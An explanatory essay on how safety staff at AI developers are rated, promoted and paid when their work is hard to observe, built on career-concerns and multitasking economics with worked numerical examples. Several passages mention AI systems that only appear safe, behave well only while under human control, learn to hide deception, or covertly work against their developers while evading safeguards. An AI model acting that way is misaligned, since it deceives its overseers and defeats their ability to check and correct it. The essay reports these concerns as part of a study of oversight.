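# Career incentives for safety staff at AI developers when their work is hard to observe

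## What safety staff do and how their employers judge them

Safety staff at AI developers are employees whose main job is to find, reduce or judge the risks of their employer's AI systems. Some work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at technology companies that build AI into their products. As in other jobs, their ratings, promotions and outside offers depend on what managers, promotion committees and rival firms believe about their work. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the incentive to work hard now because present results shape what employers will believe later.

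Much safety work is hard to judge because when it succeeds, often nothing happens, and its quality may not show for years. An employer who cannot tell good safety work from bad may reward the wrong people, and staff who notice this may change what they work on.

The jobs vary a good deal. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) draws on 79 job postings and interviews with 14 people in industry. It identifies seven occupations: technical researcher, policy and social science researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. The study covers responsible AI staff, who work on fairness, transparency, privacy and related harms, usually alongside product teams. Job titles are a poor guide to how visible the work is, since one engineer may build a filter that millions of people encounter while another spends the year fixing security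 holes that nobody else knew about.

### Who can see the work

Visibility describes who can see a person's results, whether only the manager, the whole company, or other possible employers as well. Informativeness is how much an observer can learn from a result about the ability or effort behind it. A result is verifiable if a third party could check it well enough to base a rating, a bonus or a contract on it.

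The evidence that is easiest to verify may not be the most informative about an employee. Everyone at a company can see that a year passed without an accident, but this reveals little about any one employee because luck could produce the same result. A manager who reads a careful memo may learn a lot about its writer but still have nothing that would persuade a committee.

| Kind of work | Who sees it | When its quality shows | What a poor version looks like from outside |
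|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | The whole field, including other employers | Over months or years, as others test it or build on it | A polished paper that nobody ends up using |
| Evaluations with scores | The manager and the launch team; the public, if the company releases the scores | Partly at once, fully when the model meets real users | A reassuring score from a test that misses the danger |
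| Safeguards in a product | Product teams, users and attackers | Quickly for crude failures, late for rare misuse | Few complaints, because no serious attacker has tried yet |
| Security upkeep | Mostly the team itself | When an intruder tries to get in | The same quiet that good upkeep produces |
| Advice against a launch | The few people who take the decision | Often never | A colleague who causes delay, or one who never objects |
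| Prevention of an accident | At most a few close colleagues | Rarely | An uneventful year |

Of the work safety staff do, published research reaches the widest audience. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% concerned better ways of using human feedback in training, and 24% concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal numbers. The count is more than two years old, and the mix has probably changed. According to the paper, research may stay inside a company because it might help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to write it up. The paper notes that interpretability research is fairly unproblematic to publish, while some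 work on resisting attacks is safer to withhold. Two researchers of equal skill can therefore leave the same company with very different public records.

Some safeguards also improve the product. Delaney and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Staff who build such safeguards can claim credit for improving the product, which staff who patch servers usually can't do.

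Some safety work is published on a fixed date. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with each major launch, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Advice against the same launch would leave much less of a record. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that protects employees' right to raise issues, including those about AI safety. Such a policy may protect an employee who objects, but it doesn't help a rating committee judge whether the objection was sound.

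### Four difficulties, and why apparent success can mislead

"Hard to measure" covers four separate difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest problem in judging safety staff is that their effort is hard to see. Suppose a security engineer spends a month checking who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and reports no problem. The engineer could have submitted the same report without doing the work. Closer supervision would help, but it has drawbacks.

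Supervising safety staff does not reveal what would have happened without their work. Suppose a team persuades its company to delay a launch by three weeks and repair a filter. Nobody can observe the launch that would otherwise have taken place, and even the team cannot be sure that it would have gone wrong. Comparing the product with similar ones released without the repair might help, if any exist.

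Nobody can verify the quality of some safety work, even when both the effort and the result are visible. If a researcher changes a model's training to make it deceive people less, the manager's chart may show fewer deceptive answers. The model may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception, and the chart would look the same either way. Outside experts with enough access could reduce this uncertainty. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. Its findings will be about the company's systems, so they will not directly show how well the person who built the safeguards did their job.

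Late results are a separate problem. A researcher may develop a method for supervising models more capable than any that exist. If the method can't be properly tested for two years and the company reviews staff twice a year, the researcher will receive four ratings before the test. The employer could solve this problem by holding back part of the reward until then.

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, wrote about the verification problem in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes that AI safety were like car safety. Engineers crash test cars, the results give a fairly good indication of what a real crash would do, and any faults that slip through tend to cause a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why a good test result means less for AI:

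- The Lance Armstrong problem: an intelligent system may behave well or merely appear to, as the cyclist appeared unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation.
- The King Lear problem: good behaviour while humans are in control is weak evidence about behaviour once they are not, and nobody can safely run that test.
- The lab mice problem: researchers have to study today's weaker systems in order to learn about stronger ones.
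- The first contact problem: systems far beyond human ability may differ from anything that earlier methods could prepare for.

Karnofsky's argument is about models, but it also applies to the people who work on them. If an employer can't tell whether a model is safe, it can't tell whether the employee responsible for its safety did the job.

It does not apply to all safety work, however. Karnofsky grants that testing for toxic language is relatively straightforward. He also expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, and it does seem to have eased, since thezvi mentions new reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Introducing a later interview with Karnofsky, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says safety work used to be frustrating and offer little feedback. According to Karnofsky, that has now reversed, and there is plenty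 of concrete work to do. Concrete tasks give a manager something to observe, but they do not solve the Lance Armstrong problem, because a model that hides its behaviour can also pass a concrete test.

### From self-review to pay

Large technology companies judge their staff through a cycle whose main steps are fairly standard. GitLab, a software company but not a frontier developer, is unusually open about the details. *Talent Assessment*, a page in its public handbook, gives dates for 2026: self-assessment in mid-January, managers' ratings at the end of that month, calibration meetings through February, a pay review in March, and promotions and new pay from 1 May.

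A performance review starts with the employee's own account of their work. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amazon asks corporate staff for three to five accomplishments that reflect their best work. Someone who shipped a feature can simply list it, but someone who spent the period working to prevent an incident has to argue that it would otherwise have happened, and may not be free to describe the weakness they fixed.

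Colleagues then add comments. At Google, the manager sends out the requests and later summarises the replies for a committee, as the career-advice site Taro explains, so a colleague's view reaches the committee only if that colleague is asked and the summary includes it. Meta's employees spent more than 330,000 hours per cycle on peer feedback, according to internal figures cited by People Matters. Fewer than 25% of managers found it particularly useful, according to Storyboard18's *Meta overhauls performance reviews with 300% bonus push for top talent*. Safety staff face a further problem because the colleagues who saw their work most closely may be the ones whose launch it delayed.

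Work that is hard to observe is most likely to be recognized by the employee's manager, who knows most about it. But the manager's ratings have to fit a scale and an expected distribution. GitLab weights job responsibilities at 60% and general competencies at 40%, and expects about a quarter of staff to reach the top band for performance. Meta, itself an AI developer, expects to label about 20% of employees "Outstanding", 70% "Excellent", 7% "Needs Improvement" and 3% "Not Meeting Expectations". Angelo describes Meta's new system as grading output rather than effort, which is awkward for safety staff whose best result is that something harmful doesn't happen.

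Next, managers meet to compare and adjust ratings, a step known as calibration. Strategic Finance's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process* describes a committee that generally sits one level above the supervisor who gave the rating. In GitLab's *Calibration* schedule, the discussion moves from the team to the group and then to a whole stage of the product, further from the work each time. GitLab also advises managers to concentrate on outliers, so they may never discuss a solid safety engineer in the middle of the scale.

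The evidence is mixed on whether calibration committees mark down work that is hard to observe. In *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, Karen Sedatole and colleagues found that committees changed only 25% of ratings, mostly downwards, and were less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy. Where they knew little, they tended to defer to the supervisor. The study is relevant to safety staff because, according to Emory Business' *Performance ratings* (2018), it used more than 1,300 ratings from a multinational's internal audit department, whose staff check the rest of the company. Calibrated ratings bunched closer together, which made it harder to tell a stand-out auditor from an average one.

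A second study, *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process* by Bol, De Aguiar and Lill, examined 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one company. Supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny and defend their ratings ended up with higher ratings for their employees, even after the researchers controlled for employee performance. A safety team's ratings may therefore depend on how its manager fares in the calibration meeting. Neither study compares visible work with invisible work, so applying their findings to safety staff is an inference.

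Promotion usually needs a written case, or packet. Google rates staff once a year and promotes twice a year. The manager writes the packet, and Taro advises candidates to have clear artifacts to support it. GitLab's *Promotion Document Style Guide* calls for a business justification and for specific results, such as an average cut of 180 milliseconds on the five most visited endpoints, rather than a claim to have "significantly improved" performance. This is a sensible guard against exaggeration, but work that produces no natural number will be hard to include. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes a 2022-era estimate by the developer Noah Kantrowitz that one senior promotion at Google, from level 6 to level 7, is worth about $200,000 a year.

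The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) advises engineers who build evaluations to report the harm their work prevented. Besides writing that the rate of regressions (changes that make a model worse) fell to 4%, they should add that the rate for peer teams was 11% and that the difference spared customers an estimated eight degradations in half a year. This seems like good career advice, but the eight degradations never happened, the engineer who benefits from the estimate also made it, and a committee can hardly check it.

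Ratings then affect pay. Meta pays bonuses after each of its two yearly review cycles, bases equity grants (company shares) on the average of the two ratings, and decides salary increases at year-end, People Matters reports. An "Outstanding" rating multiplies the individual bonus by 200%, according to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff*, and Angelo reports 115% for "Excellent". On a hypothetical base bonus of $20,000 for the half-year, the top rating would pay $40,000 and the next one $23,000. An employee who got the lower rating because their best work was left out at some stage of the review would lose $17,000, and probably some equity too.

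OpenAI works differently, at least for product engineers. *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), which draws on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, head of engineering for ChatGPT, describes regular one-to-one feedback, small calibration sessions and promotions at any time of year. Less paperwork may make it easier for a manager who understands the work to reward it. But the stated aim is to recognize work soon after it is done, which helps little when the results come years later. This is one executive's account, and safety teams may have other arrangements.

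### Penalty or premium?

This suggests the hypothesis that safety staff get lower ratings and slower promotion than equally able colleagues who ship products because safety work is hard to observe, and that the gap widens as the work becomes harder to observe.

The rival hypothesis is that safety staff are rewarded because employers and outsiders value them. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good reputation for safe development probably helps a company attract talent and customers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, claims that AI companies are scared of their staff deciding that the companies are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If so, safety staff have bargaining power that doesn't appear in their promotion packets. But a company can value having a safety team and still promote only the members whose work is visible,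 so both hypotheses could be true of different people on the same team.

Personnel records could do much to decide between these possibilities. An analyst would need ratings, promotion dates, pay (including equity) and departures for safety staff and other technical staff, matched by level, experience and earlier performance, and would have to sort the safety staff by the kinds of work in the table above. If invisible work is penalized, people in security upkeep or prevention should fall behind colleagues of similar ability who publish. If safety work carries a general premium, they should keep up with or overtake comparable product engineers. If only the published researchers pull ahead, the premium is for visible work.

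Average pay alone would reveal little about whether safety staff are penalized for work that is hard to observe. Some people accept less money to work on safety because they care about it, which would look like a penalty even under a fair review system. Scarce skills could also raise pay and hide a real penalty in ratings. Better evidence would come from cases where the same person's work becomes more visible, such as when a company lets a researcher publish work it had kept internal, or when an incident shows that an old warning was right. If the person's ratings and outside offers then jump, the earlier ones had missed some of the work's value. Frontier developers publish very little of this information, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

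## How noisy results shape reputation and effort

Without personnel records, the economic theory of career concerns is the best guide to how employers treat work they can barely see. Most of this theory rests on a model that Bengt Holmstrom wrote in 1982. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999) responds to economist Eugene Fama's suggestion that managers who worry about their reputations will work hard without any bonus. Holmstrom found that this holds only under narrow assumptions. His model also describes precisely how noise affects effort.

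### Ability, effort and luck

Each year an employee produces a result, which is the sum of three things:

*result = ability + effort + luck*

Nobody, including the employee, knows the employee's ability. Everyone starts with the same estimate of it, which has precision h0. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty. Luck averages zero and has precision h. Employers see the result but not how much ability, effort and luck each contributed, and only the employee knows how much effort went in. Employers fix pay at the start of each year, with no bonus. Because they compete for staff, they pay what they expect the employee to produce.

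The incentive to work then follows in five steps.

1. Employers work out how much effort a sensible employee would put into this job and subtract it from the result, which leaves ability plus luck.
2. They compare this figure with their old estimate of ability and move part of the way towards it: *new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − expected effort − old estimate)*.
3. The weight w on the nth result is *h / (h0 + nh)*. Before that result arrives, the estimate has precision h0 + (n − 1)h. The result adds h, and its weight is its share of the new total.
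4. The next wage equals the new estimate of ability plus the effort that employers expect next year. One more unit of effort this year therefore raises the next wage by w.
5. The employee adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals w.

### Clear and noisy results over three years

Suppose that h0 is 1 and one unit is worth $10,000 a year, so employees' abilities typically differ from the average by about $10,000. Luck typically moves the result by $5,000 in a job with clear results (h = 4) and by $20,000 in a job with noisy results (h = 0.25). The last two columns show how much the next wage rises when a result beats expectations by $10,000.

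| Year | Weight, clear results | Weight, noisy results | Pay rise, clear results | Pay rise, noisy results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.17 | $4,400 | $1,700 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | $3,100 | $1,400 |

Noise weakens the incentive to work. If the cost of effort is half its square (a common simplification), effort equals the weight, so the first employee puts in $8,000 worth of effort in the first year and the second $2,000 worth, though they may be equally able and conscientious. Ideally, the employer would want $10,000 worth from each, since up to that point an extra dollar of output costs the employee less than a dollar.

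A reputation also takes longer to settle when results are noisy. Between the first year and the third, the weight employers give a new result falls by about 62% in the clear job but only 29% in the noisy one. After three results, employers' estimate of ability is typically off by about $2,800 in the clear job and $7,600 in the noisy one. An employee who starts badly therefore has more time to recover in the noisy job. But in any given year, an employee with noisy results still has less reason to work than a colleague with the same experience and clear results.

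The formula implies that experienced engineers gain less from good results if they move to safety work. For example, three years of clear results on products let employers estimate an engineer's ability with precision 13. If the engineer stays, beating expectations by $10,000 raises the next wage by about $2,350. If the engineer moves to safety work with noisy results, the same success raises it by about $190. This assumes that the same ability matters in both jobs. If employers think safety work needs a different talent, they start again with a less precise estimate, and new results change it more.

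The table counts only the next wage, but effort also affects later ones. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of Holmstrom's algebra without changing his main results, and gives the full incentive as the discounted sum of the effects on all future wages. Suppose that the employee values each year's pay at 90% of the previous year's. Over the next three wages, one unit of effort in the first year is worth 1.30 units in the clear job and 0.42 in the noisy one, so the ratio between the jobs falls from four to one to about three to one. Because 1.30 is greater than 1, the employee with clear results works harder than is efficient, which fits Holmstrom's prediction that young people overinvest in effort while employers are still assessing them.

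If ability never changes, employers eventually learn it and the incentive fades away. Holmstrom therefore also considers ability that drifts from year to year, as it might in a field where useful skills go out of date. Employers' uncertainty then settles at a constant level, and so does the incentive:

*marginal cost of effort = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)*

Here β is the discount factor (0.9 in the example) and μ is the weight that employers give their old estimate. If the yearly drift has a tenth of the variance of the initial uncertainty, μ is 0.54 in the clear job and 0.85 in the noisy one. The incentives are then 0.81 and 0.57, a much smaller gap than in the table. Noisy results weaken incentives here by delaying the reward, so they matter most to people who are impatient or expect to leave the field soon.

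All of this assumes that every possible employer sees the results. If only the manager can read a careful memo, no rival firm will bid up the writer's pay. So when few people see precise results, the incentive to work hard can be as weak as when everyone sees noisy ones.

### Why effort does not fool employers

In equilibrium, employers in this model don't overestimate the employee's ability, because they know the incentives and expect the effort. The employee works anyway, since doing less would look like a lack of ability, a situation Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

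In the first year of the clear job, employers expect $8,000 worth of effort. An employee who does nothing saves the $3,200 that effort would cost. But the result is $8,000 lower on average, which employers take as a sign of lower ability, and the next wage falls by $6,400. In the noisy job, employers expect only $2,000 worth of effort, and an employee who does nothing saves $200 and loses $400. Shirking therefore leaves the employee $3,200 worse off in the clear job but only $200 worse off in the noisy one, where a slight distaste for the work could be enough to make them shirk.

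This reasoning requires employers to guess correctly how hard people are trying, which is difficult. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2004), in *An experimental test of career concerns*, tested it on 84 people, mostly students, in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. In each group of seven, three people played managers and four played firms for 12 rounds. Each round, managers were given a new ability, which they were not told, and chose how much effort to make, with more effort costing them more. Ability and effort each ranged from 0 to 19. The firms saw the managers' results and bid to hire them. A firm that hired a manager earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so it gained nothing from the manager's effort.

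In the "hidden ability" treatment, firms saw only the sum of a manager's ability and effort. The theory allows any effort from 0 to 12 in this treatment, depending on how firms would interpret unusual results. In the "revealed ability" treatment, firms saw ability separately, so managers had no reason to make an effort, and the theory predicts none.

| | Hidden ability | Revealed ability |
|---|---|---|
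| Average effort | 8.13 | 4.19 |
| Choices of zero effort | 17% | 46% |
| Rise in wage offer per extra unit of ability | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Rise in wage offer per extra unit of effort | 0.39 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Hiding ability roughly doubled effort, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Firms in the hidden treatment rewarded effort and ability about equally, as they should if they can't tell the two apart. Managers didn't fool the firms much, since firms later estimated average effort at 9.88, somewhat above the true figure. The result under revealed ability is harder to explain, because the theory predicts zero effort and the average was 4.19. Koch and colleagues point out that when the predicted effort is zero, every mistake pushes the average up.

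The experiment supports the mechanism, but its setting differs greatly from a workplace. Luck did not affect results, so the experiment did not test whether noisier results reduce effort, the prediction that matters most for safety staff. Managers got a new ability level every round, so they could not build a lasting reputation. Participants earned about €10 for a session of about an hour.

A similar experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka found the opposite pattern. Average first-period effort was 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was revealed. In that design, effort benefited the firm, and firms set a wage before the managers chose their effort. Koch and colleagues suspect that managers responded to generous wages by working harder, and that this works better when the firm can see the effort. Good safety work also benefits the employer, so in this respect the second design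 is closer to a real safety team. An employee who wants to reciprocate fair treatment may work harder when the employer can see the effort, regardless of the effect on their reputation.

### When more information reduces effort

In Holmstrom's model, clearer results always lead to more effort. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows that this is not true in general, so employers cannot assume that finding out more about what safety staff do will increase their effort.

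In the general version of the model, the marginal cost of effort equals the covariance between ability and a "likelihood ratio", which measures how strongly a result points to extra effort. This means workers have more reason to make an effort when the results it makes more likely are also the ones employers take as signs of ability. Suppose employers already see one result and then get a second piece of information. Effort rises if, given the first result, more effort pushes the new information in the direction employers read as ability, and falls if it pushes the other way.

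Staff work harder when their employer knows how much luck affected their results. If a company learns how many serious attackers tried to get round a filter this year, it can infer more from the filter's record about the ability of the people who built it. Independent evidence of ability reduces effort. An employer already convinced by a researcher's brilliant doctoral thesis has less to learn from this year's work, so the researcher has less to gain from doing it well.

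Some information makes hard work look bad. Dewatripont and colleagues imagine a worker who operates a machine. The employer can't see how much the worker produces, but can see the machine's condition, which depends partly on the worker's talent and gets worse with use. The worker protects their reputation by using the machine less. Safety work could have the same problem if outsiders judge a team by the number of known flaws in its product, because the team that searches hardest may look the worst.

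Reporting less detail can also raise effort. In another of their examples, students have a talent of 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and don't know which. Working adds 1 to a student's grade, and students work only if they expect it to raise employers' estimate of their talent by more than 0.5. If employers see exact grades, working helps only a student with talent 0, who then looks like a 1. The expected gain is 1/3, so nobody works. Now suppose employers see only whether the grade was at least 1. If everyone works, everyone passes, and employers value each student at the average talent of 2. A student who doesn't work has a one-in-three chance of failing and being valued at 0. The expected loss is 2/3, so everyone works.

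The example depends on an unusual distribution of talent. Dewatripont and colleagues show that when there is only one result, making it noisier never increases effort if a higher result is evidence of both greater ability and greater effort. Ordinary bell-shaped distributions meet this condition.

Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, argues that even these conditions are not enough, because they hold fixed the effort that employers expect. When a company changes what it reveals, employers revise that expectation and so read the results differently. In Rodina's example with three levels of effort, only the lowest is stable when employers see everything. If they expect the middle level, success impresses them so much that the employee wants to work even harder. If they expect the highest level, success impresses them less and the employee drops to the lowest. A report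 that conceals some of the successes reduces the reward just enough to make the middle level stable.

Rodina shows that full disclosure produces the most effort under one further condition, that working harder makes the result more informative about ability. Holmstrom's model meets this condition, but some real tasks may not. A difficult task meets it because anyone who doesn't try will fail, so results reveal ability only among those who tried. On a routine task, anyone who tries will succeed and ability shows only when people are careless, so employers who expect everyone to try learn nothing about ability from a success.

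For safety staff, inventing a way to detect deception in a model is a difficult task in Rodina's sense, while checking who has access to a model's weights is closer to a routine one. Making the access checks more transparent would help an employer see whether somebody did them, but it wouldn't help someone who did them well stand out.

Promotions also complicate incentives because they come in steps. Rodina considers an employee who cares only about meeting the standard for promotion, and finds that a company can typically get more effort by also promoting people who fall just short, provided that outsiders see only the promotion, not the result behind it.

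In *Reputation, career concerns, and job assignments*, Martinez adds a ladder of jobs to Holmstrom's model. Higher jobs make more use of talent, so a given improvement in reputation is worth more to someone close to getting one. People with better reputations therefore usually have stronger incentives, and a more precise initial estimate of ability can raise effort instead of lowering it. If safety teams have fewer senior posts than product teams, safety staff could have weaker incentives even when both teams' results are equally clear.

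### Avoiding revealing projects

So far the employee has chosen only how hard to work. Holmstrom also considers employees who choose which projects to propose, and they may prefer projects with noisy results.

Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of being talented. One project succeeds 90% of the time for talented people and 10% of the time for others. After a success, employers put the chance of talent at 90%, and after a failure at 10%. A second project has success rates of 60% and 40%, so employers' estimate moves only to 60% or 40%. The estimate averages 50% for both projects. An employee who dislikes risk will prefer the second project, or no project at all, even if the first is worth far more to the company.

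Matters are worse if the employee can't prove how promising a project is. In Holmstrom's example, even an employee who doesn't mind risk ends up proposing nothing. A safety researcher under the same pressure could avoid a decisive test of their own method and choose a study whose failure everyone would excuse. But Holmstrom notes that employees who know their employer underrates them may welcome a project that would reveal their ability, and that taking it on may itself be a sign of talent.

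### Bonuses in place of reputation

A bonus can make up for weak career incentives. If the company pays a share b of each result as a bonus, one more unit of effort raises the employee's pay by b now and the next wage by w. Ignoring discounting and risk, effort is efficient when b + w = 1. In the clear job from the table, the efficient bonus is 20% of the result in the first year, 56% in the second and 69% in the third. In the noisy job, it is 80%, 83% and 86%.

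Bonuses should therefore grow over a career, as reputation motivates employees less. Holmstrom expected the need for extra incentives to be small early in a career for this reason. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1992) studies how to design bonuses for employees who also care about their reputations. Koch and colleagues count it among the relatively few papers that offer field evidence on the theory, and attribute the shortage to the difficulty of knowing what information real employers had.

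The noisy job needs the larger bonus, but a bonus works worst there. Luck alone would typically move first-year pay by $16,000 under an 80% bonus on the noisy result, compared with $1,000 under a 20% bonus on the clear result. Most people would want higher average pay to accept that much risk, so the company would probably settle for a smaller bonus and less effort. Rodina points out that career incentives, unlike bonuses, cost the company nothing extra. Rodina also shows that if the company bases the bonus on the same blurred report that outsiders see, the blurring weakens both incentives.

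A bonus also has to be tied to a result that someone can verify, and much safety work doesn't produce one. When only some of a job's tasks have verifiable results, a bonus for those tasks may just draw effort away from the others.

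## Choosing between work that shows and work that does not

Reputation can draw effort away from unmeasured tasks just as a bonus can. Most safety staff do more than one kind of work. An engineer may build a filter on Monday and look for security holes in the company's servers on Tuesday, and usually nobody else can tell how carefully they did either task.

### One ability, two tasks

The one-task model extends to this engineer if the same ability helps with both tasks. As in the earlier example, the precision is 1 for employers' first estimate of ability, 4 for the filter results and 0.25 for the server results. The filter is the "visible" task and the servers are the "hidden" task, although employers see both results and only the noise differs.

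Employers weight each result by its share of the total precision:

*weight on a task = precision of its result / (prior precision + precision of both results)*

The weight is 4 / 5.25 = 0.762 for the visible task, the filter, and 0.25 / 5.25 = 0.048 for the hidden one, the servers. If each task has its own cost of effort, of the same form as before, the engineer's effort on each again equals its weight. The engineer then puts $7,620 worth of effort into the filter and $480 worth into the servers, a ratio of 16 to 1. The employer would want $10,000 worth on each.

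| | Effort on visible task | Effort on hidden task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, hidden results noisy (precision 0.25) | $7,620 | $480 | 16 to 1 |
| Both tasks, hidden results clearer (precision 1) | $6,670 | $1,670 | 4 to 1 |
| Hidden task only, results noisy | None | $2,000 | Not applicable |

An engineer with only the servers to look after would put $2,000 worth of effort into them, so adding the filter cuts that effort by about three-quarters. The effort falls because the filter gives employers a better guide to the engineer's ability, so they give less weight to the servers. Lack of time isn't the cause, since the two tasks don't compete for time in the example.

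Now suppose an experienced colleague starts reviewing the server work, which raises the precision of its results to 1. The weights become 0.667 and 0.167. Effort on the servers more than triples, but effort on the filter falls by $950, so total effort hardly changes. The review is still worthwhile. It raises output minus the cost of effort from about $5,180 to $5,970, because the engineer had neglected the servers so badly that extra effort there costs little.

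These figures depend on the assumption that the engineer cares only about the next wage and takes no satisfaction in secure servers, which is probably unfair to many safety staff. They also depend on luck on one task being unrelated to luck on the other, and on every possible employer seeing the reviewer's findings, although in practice the developer may keep a review private.

If the tasks need unrelated talents, employers learn about each talent only from its own task. If employers also value both talents equally, the weights are 0.80 for filter work and 0.20 for server work. Clearer server results raise the server weight to 0.50 without changing the filter weight. But if employers want only people who can build filters, a reputation for server work has no career value, however clear the results.

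Competition for the same hours makes things much worse for the hidden task. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, add a term to the cost of effort for tasks that compete:

*cost = a²/2 + b²/2 + γab*

Here a is effort on the visible task, b is effort on the hidden one, and γ measures how much the two compete, from 0 (not at all) towards 1 (an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other). Even the first bit of hidden work is now tiring, at a rate of γa, because the engineer is already busy. The engineer does no hidden work if its weight is less than γ times the weight on the visible task. With noisy results, that happens once γ exceeds 1/16, which is very mild competition, whereas with the better review γ would have to exceed 1/4.

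### Why a bonus can backfire

Economists call the shift of effort towards measured tasks the multitasking problem. The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography classes answers to the statewide tests.

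Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for flat pay because most people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and, up to that point, don't much mind how they divide their time. They will therefore divide it as the employer asks. A bonus on the measured task makes an hour spent there more valuable to them than an hour spent on anything else. If hours are fully interchangeable, even a small bonus moves all of them to the measured task. If the job is also worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer has paid extra for work with no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, even if the employee doesn't mind risk and the measured task can be measured perfectly.

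When hours are only partly interchangeable, some bonus may be worth paying. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, who would do some of each task unpaid and whose costs have the form above, their formula reduces to:

*best bonus = value of measured task − γ × value of unmeasured task*

If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and γ is 0.5, the best bonus is 50% of the measured result. If the unmeasured task is instead worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus is zero. γ is negative when doing one task makes the other easier, as when an engineer learns a filter's weaknesses by building it. The bonus should then exceed the value of the measured task.

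Safety staff could face this problem if their company paid them for evaluation scores. A researcher could quickly raise a score and earn the bonus by training the model on similar questions, but would earn nothing for looking for dangers that the evaluation misses.

Separate jobs may avoid the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical people should make only one person responsible for each task, since a shared bonus exposes both people to the same luck. If the two jobs demand different amounts of attention, one person should take the tasks that are easiest to monitor, with strong bonuses and a heavier workload, and the other should take the rest. By this reasoning, a separate safety team on flat salaries could be good design, and the flat pay needn't mean that the company values the team less.

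Some tasks can't be assigned to different people, however. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a production worker can always work faster by taking less care. An AI company can move server checks to another team, but whoever trains a model will also affect how honest it is, whatever their job description.

Employers can also restrict the activities that compete with an employee's main work. In the same model, the harder the main work is to measure, the tighter these restrictions should be during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this partly explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. For safety staff, it could mean tighter limits on side projects than for colleagues on sales commission.

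Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from other industries. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics companies and found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows directly that a bonus reduced unmeasured work.

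### Balancing bonuses against careers

Holmstrom and Milgrom leave out reputation. Kaarbøe and Olsen put it back, for an employee who doesn't mind risk and works on a measured task and an unmeasured one. Their best first-period bonus is:

*value of measured task − career incentive on it + γ × (career incentive on unmeasured task − value of unmeasured task)*

In the filter and server example, suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit and γ is 0.1. With the better review, the career incentives are 0.667 for the filter and 0.167 for the servers. The company would pay a 33% bonus on filter results if it ignored the servers, but 25% if it took them into account. The 25% bonus raises effort on the filter from $6,570 to $9,090 and lowers effort on the servers from $1,010 to $760.

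With the noisy review, the company does best to give up on getting the servers checked. The career incentive for server work is 0.048, and Kaarbøe and Olsen's threshold for making it worthwhile to get effort on both tasks is about 0.095 in this example. So the company pays a 24% bonus for filters and nobody checks the servers. This assumes that every hour of server work is equally valuable. If the company could lose its most valuable model through an unchecked server, the first few hours of checking are worth far more than the rest, and the argument for flat pay is strong again.

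Reputation can also draw too much effort to the unmeasured task. Kaarbøe and Olsen assume that outsiders can see how well the employee does this task, even though no contract can reward it. That assumption fits published research better than server checks. If papers do more for a young researcher's career than they are worth to the company, the last term in the formula turns positive, and the company may need a large bonus on its own projects to win back the researcher's time. Bonuses could therefore be highest early in a career, when reputation matters most. This contradicts the usual advice that bonuses should grow with age, which Gibbons and Murphy developed for the case where a single measure captures everything the employer wants.

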